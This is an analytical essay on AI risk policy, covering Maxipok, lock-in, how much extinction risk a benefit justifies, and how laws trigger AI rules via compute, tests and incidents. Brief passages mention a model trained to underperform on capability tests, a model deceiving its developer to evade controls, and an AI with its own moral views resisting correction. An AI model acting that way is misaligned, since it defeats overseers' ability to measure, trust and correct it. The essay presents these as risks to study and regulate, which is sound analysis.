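MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most moral value from a given amount of resources "valorium". If valorium is at least a thousand times better than almost anything else people are likely to make, nearly every other future would be almost worthless compared with one devoted to it.

People's experiences provide some evidence for this. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described the moments before his epileptic seizures in similar terms. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight increases much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and the same may be true of pleasure.

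Choices between imaginary lives also count against the idea. Most of us would probably prefer ten years as good as our best experiences to three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of neutral existence. This suggests we don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best we have had. But people did not evolve to be as happy as possible, so other kinds of mind might be capable of far greater joy. In the Forethought paper, MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems reasonable because we can learn so little about other minds from any of this evidence.

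#### Divided resources and moral uncertainty

Even if valorium exists, different groups might divide up the resources of space and use them differently. If the groups that make valorium control 30% of the resources, the future will have about 30% of the possible value. That percentage could be higher or lower, and people today might be able to change which groups get a larger share.

The commenter who doubted there would be vast suffering replied that division could support Dichotomy. If there are very many groups, their successes and failures will average out, so the total will be predictable and hard to change. This is a good objection if the groups develop independently. But if they all use AI systems descended from the same few models, a flaw in those models' values could affect all the groups at once, and their results would no longer average out.

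MacAskill and Assadi also argue from uncertainty. Nobody knows whether civilisations converge, whether value has a limit or whether anything like valorium exists. If we average a distribution that has two clusters with others that don't, the result has some probability in the middle.

They admit that this argument is too quick. If the best futures are far more valuable under the views that support Dichotomy, those views could dominate the average even if they are improbable. But if high stakes are a reason to take seriously the view that the best things are 1,000 times better than ordinary ones, we should also consider the view that they are 100,000 times better, which doesn't seem 100 times less likely, and then the view that they are ten billion times better. Each view outweighs the one before, and the expected value grows without limit.

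#### Do any smaller changes last?

Maxipok could still be right if Dichotomy is false. Perhaps the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values all fade over thousands of years, and only extinction is permanent. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would support the narrower rule of maximising the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives. An AI that killed everyone and built its own civilisation would satisfy that rule, so people who followed it would have no reason to work on aligning AI with human values.

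They think smaller changes can last through lock-in, in which civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Someone could give an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work, the task of enforcing a constitution. Unlike human officials, it could store copies of itself in many places and compare them with the original to check that its goals had not changed. Space settlement might also cause lock-in, because the distances between stars would make a settled star system easy to defend and the first division of territory could be permanent. A dictator could use ten years in power to secure another twenty, and then use AGI to rule indefinitely.

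MacAskill and Assadi think such a lock-in is at least as likely this century as human extinction. This is a judgement about technologies that don't yet exist. The commenter who thought that many groups' results would average out also doubted that an AGI's goals would stay fixed as it learned new facts and its concepts changed. But the argument against Maxipok doesn't require lock-in to be certain. If the world government's authoritarian effects had only a one in four chance of being permanent, and otherwise soon disappeared, the expected loss would be about 1.25%, still more than the 1% gain from removing the risk.

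### Judging Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Cotton-Barratt argues in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies* that calling Maxipok false is a "type error". A heuristic is not a statement about the world, and nobody expects it to give the right answer every time. We should ask how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics that the same people might reasonably have adopted. The stronger claim that almost everyone who wants to improve the world impartially should use Maxipok as a guiding principle can be false, and Cotton-Barratt has argued against it too.

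He also notes that MacAskill and Assadi prove only that better actions exist. The world-government case shows that the action with the greatest existential impact can be a mistake, but not how to recognise such cases in practice. MacAskill and Assadi do suggest other goals, such as distributing power over AI more widely. Cotton-Barratt replies that they haven't shown that people who pursued these goals would do better on average than people who followed Maxipok.

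Suppose an organisation makes 100 large decisions. Following Maxipok leads it to choose wrongly in five of them, losing 4 units of value each time, for a total loss of 20. A broader rule, "make the long-term future as good as possible", would lead to no mistakes if people applied it perfectly, but it requires them to judge which values and institutions will be best. They misjudge 15 of the decisions and lose 2 units each time, for a total loss of 30. In this example Maxipok is the better rule, even though the broader one has a better aim. Nobody has collected real figures of this kind, so we don't know which rule works better in practice.

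Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker version of Dichotomy more plausible, in which most lock-ins with predictable, harmful effects would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. These lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, so people following Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. He accepts some exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't. If he is right, cases like the world government are uncommon, and following Maxipok leads to fewer mistakes than the philosophical argument suggests.

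Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. Another commenter argued that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision-making procedures to make permanent. This is a strong practical argument for any rule that several rivals have to follow, but a weaker one for a rule that a company adopts for itself, because the company doesn't need anyone else's consent.

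That agreement may be limited, however. One reader replied to MacAskill and Assadi that Maxipok assumes people know how to reduce existential risk, even though some want to stop or slow AI and others want careful developers to continue before less careful ones build something dangerous. But changing the aim wouldn't remove this difficulty, since anyone who wants to improve the long-term future as a whole also has to decide whether to slow AI down and answer many other questions.

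### Good reflective governance

Cotton-Barratt has proposed a second aim to complement Maxipok. He starts from the idea that a great future depends on getting many decisions right, such as which beings matter morally and how to use the resources of space. If there were 20 such decisions, each with an even chance of going well, the chance of getting them all right by luck would be about one in a million. A great future is therefore likely only if some process consistently produces good decisions. He calls this good reflective governance.

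Cotton-Barratt uses two limits on foresight to work out what people can do now. The planning horizon, usually less than 20 years away, is as far ahead as people can make sensible plans for specific events. The foresight horizon is the point after which they usually can't predict the effects of their actions at all. He thinks that most things more than a thousand years ahead are hard to reason about, and that both horizons could move closer if technology changes faster.

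Some conditions, such as extinction, are so stable that we can predict they will last beyond the foresight horizon. This gives Maxipok a practical justification that doesn't depend on the value of every possible future, because people can try to get humanity to the horizon without a catastrophe even if they can't predict what happens later. Good reflective governance might also be stable, since people who made decisions well would try to leave their successors able to do the same.

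The two targets to reach before the foresight horizon are therefore avoiding existential catastrophe and establishing good reflective governance. But Cotton-Barratt warns against trying to establish that governance within the planning horizon, because nobody yet knows what such a process needs. A thoughtful dictatorship, or an AI that reasons carefully about how to pursue a worthless goal, might also be very stable. If people committed too early, they could leave out something essential and have no way to add it later. He is less worried about including too much at the start, since a good process could discard what it didn't need.

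For now, this leaves fairly modest work. People can encourage truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity, build tools that help with these, and study what good reflective governance would require. MacAskill proposes a similar aim he calls viatopia, a condition in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, many futures remain possible and people make major decisions through careful reflection. Aiming for it doesn't require anyone to know what the best future looks like.

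The follow-up post *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* lists kinds of AI that might help. One would learn what people want and negotiate on their behalf, so that many more people could reach agreements. Another would help people identify wise actions or make progress in philosophy. Highly truthful AI could confirm that a rival was keeping a promise, without revealing the rival's secrets. Personal assistants that explain complicated information would also be useful, but they need less support because companies will probably build them anyway.

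The same post considers giving AI systems the ability to reflect on morality, as a backup in case they escape human control. An AI that took power might still work out the right thing to do. The proposal is speculative, and it could make loss of control more likely, because an AI with its own moral views might resist correction when it thought its developers were wrong.

Good reflective governance is harder to use as a rule's aim than Maxipok. We can recognise extinction, but there is no agreed test for whether a government or company has become more reflective, and almost any organisation could say that it had. A developer would need something more concrete, such as requiring independent reviewers with different moral views to examine any decision that later generations couldn't reverse.

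### Seeking eucatastrophes

A rule could also aim directly at large benefits, by making existential eucatastrophes more likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the chance of such events "existential hope". They suggest that people who want the world to be well prepared for whatever happens are trying to increase existential hope, while people who work on specific threats are trying to reduce existential risk.

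Greaves does not find this convincing. If the obstacles ahead are further dangers of catastrophe, preparing for them is simply a general way to reduce existential risk. She also shows that increasing hope and reducing risk are often the same thing.

To see why, let S be the event that people set up a fair and lasting way to govern advanced AI. Suppose the future is worth 100 on average if S happens, 20 if it doesn't, and 0 if humanity goes extinct immediately. How much the expected value changes when S happens or doesn't depends on how likely S was beforehand.

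| Chance of S | Expected value beforehand | Change if S happens | Change if S does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.8 | +79.2 | −0.8 |
| 50% | 60 | +40 | −40 |
| 99% | 99.2 | +0.8 | −79.2 |

When the chance is 50%, success raises the expected value by two thirds and failure lowers it by the same amount. If changes of that size are large enough, success is a eucatastrophe and failure is a catastrophe, so anything that makes S more likely both increases hope and reduces risk. When the chance is 1%, success would be a eucatastrophe, but failure would change almost nothing because nearly everyone expected it. When the chance is 99%, failure would be a catastrophe, but success would only confirm what people expected.

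The choice between the two aims therefore matters most for good outcomes that are now unlikely. Someone who follows Maxipok has little reason to work on an outcome with a 1% chance, because failing to achieve it is not a catastrophe. But in this example, raising its chance from 1% to 11% would add 8 units, as much as raising it from 50% to 60%.

Greaves gives another reason why the two aims can differ. We might call founding the first self-sufficient settlement beyond Earth a eucatastrophe without calling the failure to ever found one a catastrophe, because that failure isn't an event that happens on a particular day. People who looked only for catastrophic events could therefore fail to notice that they were missing the opportunity.

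Greaves thinks the practical value of this depends on whether there are plausible eucatastrophes that people can make more likely, and what resources that would take. Her examples of future eucatastrophes are broad achievements that many people already want for other reasons, so a rule would have to lead people to do something they wouldn't have done anyway.

Aiming only for a eucatastrophe would also be dangerous. Suppose one plan has a 30% chance of a future worth 100 and a 70% chance of extinction, worth 0. Another has a 29% chance of the same good future and otherwise leads to one worth 20. The second plan is much better, with an expected value of 43.2 against 30. Someone who only wanted to maximise the chance of a eucatastrophe would still choose the first, because it makes the best outcome one percentage point more likely.

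### When survival is not a sufficient aim

Most rules for AI companies don't involve a choice like the one about world government. A developer that waits two weeks before using a new model only delays some benefits. Unless the wait changes who leads the field, it probably won't change the value of the future much, so people can judge it mainly by its effect on the risk of catastrophe. Maxipok is a reasonable aim for such rules, and developers can apply it without agreeing on what the best future would be.

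It is less suitable for decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as creating a permanent world authority over AI, giving one company exclusive control of it or settling the legal rights of digital minds. For these decisions, people should also estimate trajectory impact. They can then use the formula to test an action by dividing the increase in the chance of avoiding catastrophe by the new chance. If the action would lose a larger fraction of the good future than this, it does more harm than good. The world government fails the test because it loses 5% of the future to gain 1%.

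The estimates will often be too uncertain for the test to give a clear answer. In the Forethought paper, MacAskill and Assadi suggest that important international laws and treaties include explicit reauthorisation clauses, so that the agreements expire unless governments renew them. If governments gave an AI authority its powers for ten years at a time, they could use it against an immediate danger and still have a chance to remove it if it became oppressive. The clause would help only if the authority couldn't use those ten years to make itself impossible to remove.

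## Setting how much risk a benefit can justify

A rule that lets AI development continue accepts some chance of catastrophe, so whoever writes it has to decide, openly or not, how much risk a benefit can justify. They could guard against the worst outcome whatever has to be given up, set a fixed ceiling on risk, compare costs and benefits in money, or work out which choice gives people more years of life. The highest acceptable risk can be anywhere from zero to 97%, depending on the method and the assumptions.

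### Precaution and the worst case

The precautionary principle has weak and strong forms. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a well-known weak form, under which governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. A government following it may require safety tests for an AI model before anyone has proved that the model is dangerous. But this form doesn't set a limit on risk, because governments need some other method to decide which protections are cost-effective.

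Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, nobody may introduce a potentially catastrophic technology until they have shown that it is safe. This sets the acceptable risk close to zero. But holding a technology back can also be dangerous. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite estimates for the next 100 years of a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Advanced AI might help prevent both. If every option had to be proven safe, including holding AI back, none would be allowed. People could instead require proof only for new technology, but they would then need a reason to be more lenient about existing dangers.

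Maximin is a stricter version of the same idea, in which people choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If superintelligence could kill everyone, and the worst result of doing without it is that people live ordinary lives, then under maximin they should do without it. Maximin doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability, which is attractive when informed people's estimates differ so much. But the answer would be the same if the risk were one in a billion and the benefit were a cure for every disease. And if a pandemic could kill everyone in a world without superintelligence, the worst outcomes are equally bad and maximin gives no answer.

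The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made sense only in the unusual case where people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gaining more than the guaranteed minimum, and face intolerable outcomes under the other options. Superintelligence arguably meets the first and third conditions. It doesn't meet the second for someone with a terminal illness, whose guaranteed minimum is death within months.

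### Fixed ceilings

Regulators of other dangerous technologies set numerical limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for reactor accidents to add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of accidental death, or about one in two million per year. Aviation regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen at most about once in a billion flight hours.

If AI had to meet the nuclear goal for ten years, it could expose each person to a total risk of about five in a million. A 10% risk is 20,000 times as high. However, nobody can test an AI system's escape from human control thousands of times and combine the failure rates, as engineers can with valves and engines. A developer could not show that the risk was below one in a million even if it was, so a ceiling that low would in practice be a ban.

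A ceiling also has to specify whether it applies to each model or to all models released over a period. Suppose it allows each new model a risk of catastrophe of up to 1%. If companies release 20 models at that limit and the risks are independent, the total chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. A regulator could instead set one annual limit for all developers, but would then have to divide it among them.

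### Two popular rules that conflict

One popular rule for AI has a much higher ceiling. It would bar companies from building anything that most experts think has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone. Few people would object to this rule for any other product, but whether it would bar AI depends on who counts as an expert. In the surveys described earlier, the median estimate of a similar risk was 5% among AI researchers and 25% among AI safety leaders.

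Another popular rule is to seriously consider the case for any technology that many people believe could save billions of lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. An AI that could prevent most of them would qualify. If most experts also thought that this AI had a 15% chance of killing everyone, then under these rules we would have to stop companies from building it and also seriously consider the case for building it.

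The two rules don't strictly contradict each other, since people can consider a technology without building it. A temporary halt until the risk fell below 10% might satisfy both. But the 10% ceiling doesn't depend on the size of the benefit, so it is the same for a slightly better chatbot as for a cure for ageing. The rule about saving lives sets no limit on risk.

Whether a halt is worthwhile also depends on how it ends. Under Bostrom's definition, never developing advanced AI could itself be an existential catastrophe. Suppose a ten-year halt would reduce AI risk from 10% to 4%, but has a 5% chance of becoming permanent and exposes humanity to a 1% risk from other causes. The chance of avoiding every kind of existential catastrophe is then 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.96, or 90.3%, barely better than the 90% without a halt. Someone who cared only about extinction would rate the halt much higher.

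### Cost-benefit analysis

Governments already put a price on small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to reduce their own chance of dying by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

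Shulman and Thornley use this method to assess a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost the United States less than $400 billion and to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so each American's chance of dying would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that is an expected 181,500 lives saved. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion when discounted at 7% a year for ten years.

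The package passes the test even with a low value of life, a high discount rate and no value placed on foreign lives saved. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. With figures that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, including a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The reduction in risk is the least certain number. Shulman and Thornley imagine a large set of worlds like ours and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, a reduction of at least 0.1 percentage points. This is plausible, and the package would break even at about 0.06 percentage points. But most of the money is for biological threats, with at most about $10 billion for AI, so the estimate doesn't show how much any particular AI rule would reduce risk.

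Shulman and Thornley prefer cost-benefit analysis to an approach that gives overwhelming moral weight to the loss of future generations. A government that took the latter approach might have to cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in existential risk, and voters would remove it. Under cost-benefit analysis, citizens would pay roughly what the protection is worth to them. Shulman and Thornley think this would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because governments now spend so little on reducing it that many cheap measures remain.

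The same arithmetic can set a standard for an AI rule. If a rule costs the average American $100 in delayed benefits, and we value a life at $7 million, it has to reduce that person's chance of death by at least one in 70,000. However, these prices are based on small risks. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death would not accept certain death for $10 million. We therefore can't use the value of a statistical life to decide whether a very large benefit justifies a 10% chance of extinction.

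#### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates how much a country should pay to reduce the risk if it is going to develop AI anyway. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per head.

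The right amount to spend also depends on what the money can achieve. In Jones's main example, the risk is 1% over ten years. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of money could remove more than half. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only people already alive. Including one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

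Nobody has measured how effective such spending would be, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. On average the best amount was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. Spending nothing is best if, for example, the risk is only 0.1%, or if safety spending is a fifth as effective as in the main example. The simulations are therefore a weak basis for choosing a budget, and a good reason to measure how well safety spending works.

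### Economic growth against extinction

In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for becoming richer. Suppose an AI raises consumption by 10% for every year that people use it, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. They should keep using it as long as

annual growth ÷ annual risk > value of a year of life ÷ annual consumption

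An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and a year of life is worth about $250,000, so the ratio on the right is about 6. The ratio on the left is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10, which is larger, so people should start using the AI. As they get richer, another 10% of consumption matters less to them compared with staying alive, so the ratio on the right rises. They should stop when it reaches 10.

How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. People should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a total extinction risk of 33%. If the coefficient is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. They should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4%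 risk. If the coefficient is 3, the total risk they should accept is 2%.

With a coefficient of 2, wellbeing also has an upper limit. On Jones's scale, it is 6 at today's consumption and could never exceed 7, so even an AI that immediately made everyone infinitely rich would justify at most a one in seven chance of extinction.

The answer is just as sensitive to the annual risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio on the left falls to 5. This is less than 6, so people shouldn't use the AI at all, even with a coefficient of 1. Jones chose both percentages only as illustrations, and either could be right. A one-percentage-point disagreement about annual risk can therefore change the tolerable total from 33% to zero.

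Jones found an important exception when AI greatly reduces death rates. In that case, even cautious people should accept large risks, because extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction would take away, whereas money becomes less valuable as people get richer.

### Expected years of life

Bostrom's 2026 models are about this exception. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would mean a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

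If people must launch superintelligence now or never, and the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true if x is less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. A better quality of life raises the limit. If those 60 years were twice as good as life today, they would count as 120, and the limit would be about 67%.

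#### Choosing when to launch

People may also be able to wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom assumes that research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, while about 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before the launch (0.025) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). If research removes a fraction g of the risk each year, the continuous rate of progress, r, is −ln(1 − g). Life expectancy is highest if people wait until the remaining risk has fallen to

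p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

They should launch immediately if the risk is already below that level. The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 50%.

| Remaining risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

An early launch is better when progress is either very slow or very fast. When progress is 1% a year, waiting a year removes half a percentage point of risk, which adds about 7 years to life expectancy. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing the launch. Since the launch would give them an expected 700 years of life, that chance lowers life expectancy by about 17 years, so waiting isn't worthwhile.

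When research cuts the risk by 90% a year, waiting is well worth it at first. After 20 months, the remaining risk is only about 1%. Removing all of it would add at most 14 years to life expectancy, while ordinary deaths during another year of waiting would subtract about 35. The longest waits come when research is fast enough to be useful but too slow to finish quickly.

Lower starting risks leave less to gain from waiting. At a starting risk of 5%, waiting is worthwhile only if research removes more than about 37% of the remaining risk each year.

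#### Discounting and risk aversion

In these figures, a year of life a thousand years from now counts as much as next year. If people discount future years at 3% annually, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as about 33 years, and one of 40 years as about 18. The risk limit for a now-or-never launch then falls from 97% to 44%. In the example with 10% annual progress, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3.

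Discounting has the opposite effect if superintelligence would make life much better, because impatient people want the improvement soon. If life afterwards would be twice as good, a 3% discount rate shortens the best wait in the same example from 9.2 years to 6.7. But however good life might become, people in this example shouldn't launch immediately if the risk is above 34%, because waiting would give them a better chance of the same benefit.

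Most people are also cautious about gambling with their lives and would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. Bostrom represents this caution by raising the number of discounted years to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. If life afterwards would be twice as good, this lowers the limit for a now-or-never launch from 72% to 61%. The change is modest because the exponent implies only mild risk aversion, with a coefficient of 0.26. Jones reached his cautious results with coefficients of 2 and 3, although he applied them to consumption rather than years of life.

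The best date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch, and many would not survive a long wait. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, the best date moves earlier.

#### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research is unlikely to progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress until AGI exists, because researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once they have the actual system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He therefore assumes very fast progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about another year. After that, he assumes progress will slow because researchers will have solved the easier problems.

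Under these assumptions, a pause is most useful just after AGI becomes available and before developers deploy it widely. The best length is often a few months or a few years. If developers can also control how soon they reach AGI, it is often best to speed up, because they then reach the period of fastest safety progress earlier and fewer people die in the meantime. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

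The best length for a pause may also depend on what researchers discover. In another version of the model, the risk when AGI arrives is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, so the average is 50%. Researchers run a test each time they have reduced the risk by a fifth, and the chance of failing equals the current risk. By the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. Launching early after repeated passes and continuing to work after failures is better than any pause of fixed length, but only if developers are willing to delay when the results are bad.

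Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI depends heavily on the burst of safety progress, which he assumes rather than measures. It also requires developers to pause when they reach AGI. He notes that any company's lead is now only a few months, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If competition makes a pause impossible, developers who hurry will reach the danger sooner without the extra safety.

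### Objections to Bostrom's models

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today, although much of Bostrom's earlier work was about the immense number of people who might live in the future. He also complains that Bostrom can make a case for haste and then deny having recommended it. Several readers had similar worries. Bostrom replied that considering only people alive today was not his overall view, but could be one part of a more plausible view and was therefore worth working out separately. In his paper, he leaves the interests of future generations to later work and warns that the models don't support any particular policy on their own.

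Studying one moral view at a time is reasonable, but the result changes a great deal if people care even slightly about later generations. One reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. In the example with a 50% starting risk and 10% annual progress, the wait would then grow from 9.4 years to nearly 20, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

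If only humanity's survival mattered, people could wait much longer. They would ignore the 2.5% annual chance that a person dies and consider only the annual chance of extinction from other causes. If that chance is 0.1%, they should wait about 38 years, until the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%.

Häggström also argues that the models leave out most of what people want. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in order to live to 1,000. Many people want their children to live and humanity to continue. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives but thinks it has little overall effect, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one to save their parents. He accepts that people don't want the world to end, but thinks this belongs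 in an analysis that includes future generations.

Another reader pointed out that the simplest model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97% of people to give the rest 1,400 years. Most people would consider the second plan monstrous, even though its survivors could rebuild. Bostrom answered that 97% is only the level of risk below which launching raises life expectancy, and that he had never meant such a risk was acceptable. He also thought that deliberately killing people chosen by lottery might differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These replies are fair, but they mean that life expectancy alone can't set a limit on acceptable risk.

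Other readers objected that research on ageing might let people live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment could justify a much longer wait, but he examines this only as a variation of his model and doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is. Some also pointed out that an AI, or the people who control it, could inflict something worse than death. The models give death a value of zero and don't give any outcome a lower value, so including such outcomes would reduce the tolerable risk.

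Häggström's remaining objection is that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence. He doesn't ask for everyone on Earth to agree, because he thinks that would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. A calculation of life-years can't replace consent, because a person may reasonably refuse a gamble that would raise their life expectancy. But a majority that refused would also be deciding for dying people who wanted to take the chance.

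### How the limit changes with the assumptions

The table lists the risk limits from the models of life-years, survival and economic growth. "Now or never" means that people can't wait for a safer system. If they can wait, the figure is the risk at which they should launch. For economic growth, the figure is the total risk they should accept before they stop using the AI.

| What people value | Other assumptions | Tolerable risk |
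|---|---|---|
| Their own years of life | Success gives 1,400 years; now or never | 97% |
| Their own years of life | The same, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| Their own years of life | Success gives 60 years; now or never | 33% |
| Their own years of life | Success gives 1,400 years; research removes 10% of the risk each year | 19% |
| Mostly their own years, with a 10% sacrifice for future generations | The same, from a starting risk of 50% | 6% |
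| Humanity's survival | Research removes 10% of the risk each year; 0.1% annual risk from other causes | 1% |
| Consumption | Risk aversion of 1; annual risk of 1% | 33% |
| Consumption | Risk aversion of 2; annual risk of 1% | 4% |
| Consumption | Annual risk of 2% | 0% |

When people can wait for safety research, the limit on acceptable risk falls from 97% to 19%, even if they care only about their own lifespans. This is one of the largest changes in the limit, and it involves no moral disagreement. Anyone who defends a high limit therefore has to show that waiting is impossible or that researchers would make little use of the time.

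A fixed ceiling on risk gives a company less freedom to pick convenient assumptions, as long as someone independent estimates the risk. The ceiling should probably be well below 10% if the decision affects everyone and people can wait, but the models don't support a precise number.

For many rules, a regulator only needs to know whether a particular delay would do more good than harm, not the highest tolerable risk. Suppose the risk is now 10% and success would give people 1,400 years of life. Delaying the launch by a month raises the life expectancy of people now alive if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.18 percentage points. If only humanity's survival matters, and the annual risk from other causes is 0.1%, a reduction of about 0.0075 points is enough. A regulator who expects a month's delay to lower the risk by half a point can support it on either view. If the expected reduction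 is 0.05 points, the regulator has to decide how much future generations matter.

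## Writing the rule: trigger, required action, who is bound and when it ends

Developers need to know when a rule applies to them, and outsiders need to be able to tell whether developers followed it. A complete rule states the observable condition that triggers it, what people must then do, who must do it and when the duty ends. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds two more choices: who audits the developers, and how much the auditors may see.

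### What can set a rule in motion

The main laws on advanced AI use training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model.

| Law | Threshold in operations | Extra condition for the heaviest duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million | In force |
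| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Follows California | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its compute threshold poses a systemic risk, though the developer can argue otherwise. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. California counts the compute used for fine-tuning and other later changes as well as for the original training run, according to the text of SB 53 on AGORA, a database of AI laws. New York at first covered only models that also cost more than $100 million in compute. The final version follows California's law instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

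Compute is a measurable proxy for danger. Because developers can estimate it before training starts, a rule can apply before a dangerous model exists. The calculation is fairly simple, and an outsider can compare the result with the chips the developer used. Governments also have some control over the supply of compute. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that frontier AI relies on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives anyone trying to restrain development leverage.

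Compute measures how much calculation went into training a model, not what the model can do. Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in capability if only one learned from detailed virology data. A developer can also use little compute to train a small model on a large model's answers, or make a finished model more capable by giving it longer to reason about each problem.

A capability test measures the danger more directly. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) defines the point at which AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". A company has reached it if giving up its agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. The definition is easy to understand, but no company will run that experiment, so staff would have to estimate the answer from signs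 such as how much code the agents write. Capability tests also come late, because developers can run them only once a model exists, and by then someone might steal it. A company could also train a model to do badly on a test, although the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks.

An incident is stronger evidence of danger than a test score, but it may come too late to prevent harm. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law lists involve actual harm. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, however dangerous the model is. The main incident that counts without actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get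 around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A rule can also depend on elapsed time, as waiting periods do. Applying such a rule doesn't require judging how dangerous a model is, but harmless models then have to wait as long as dangerous ones.

### How a compute threshold goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year. A dangerous ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year, 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three. If C is the compute the ability needs now, T is the legal threshold and a is the yearly improvement (here 3), developers can build the model without reaching the threshold after

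log(C ÷ T) ÷ log(a) years

For a threshold of 10^25, this is about 2.1 years. Lowering the threshold tenfold therefore gains about two years in this example, but the rule also covers many more harmless models.

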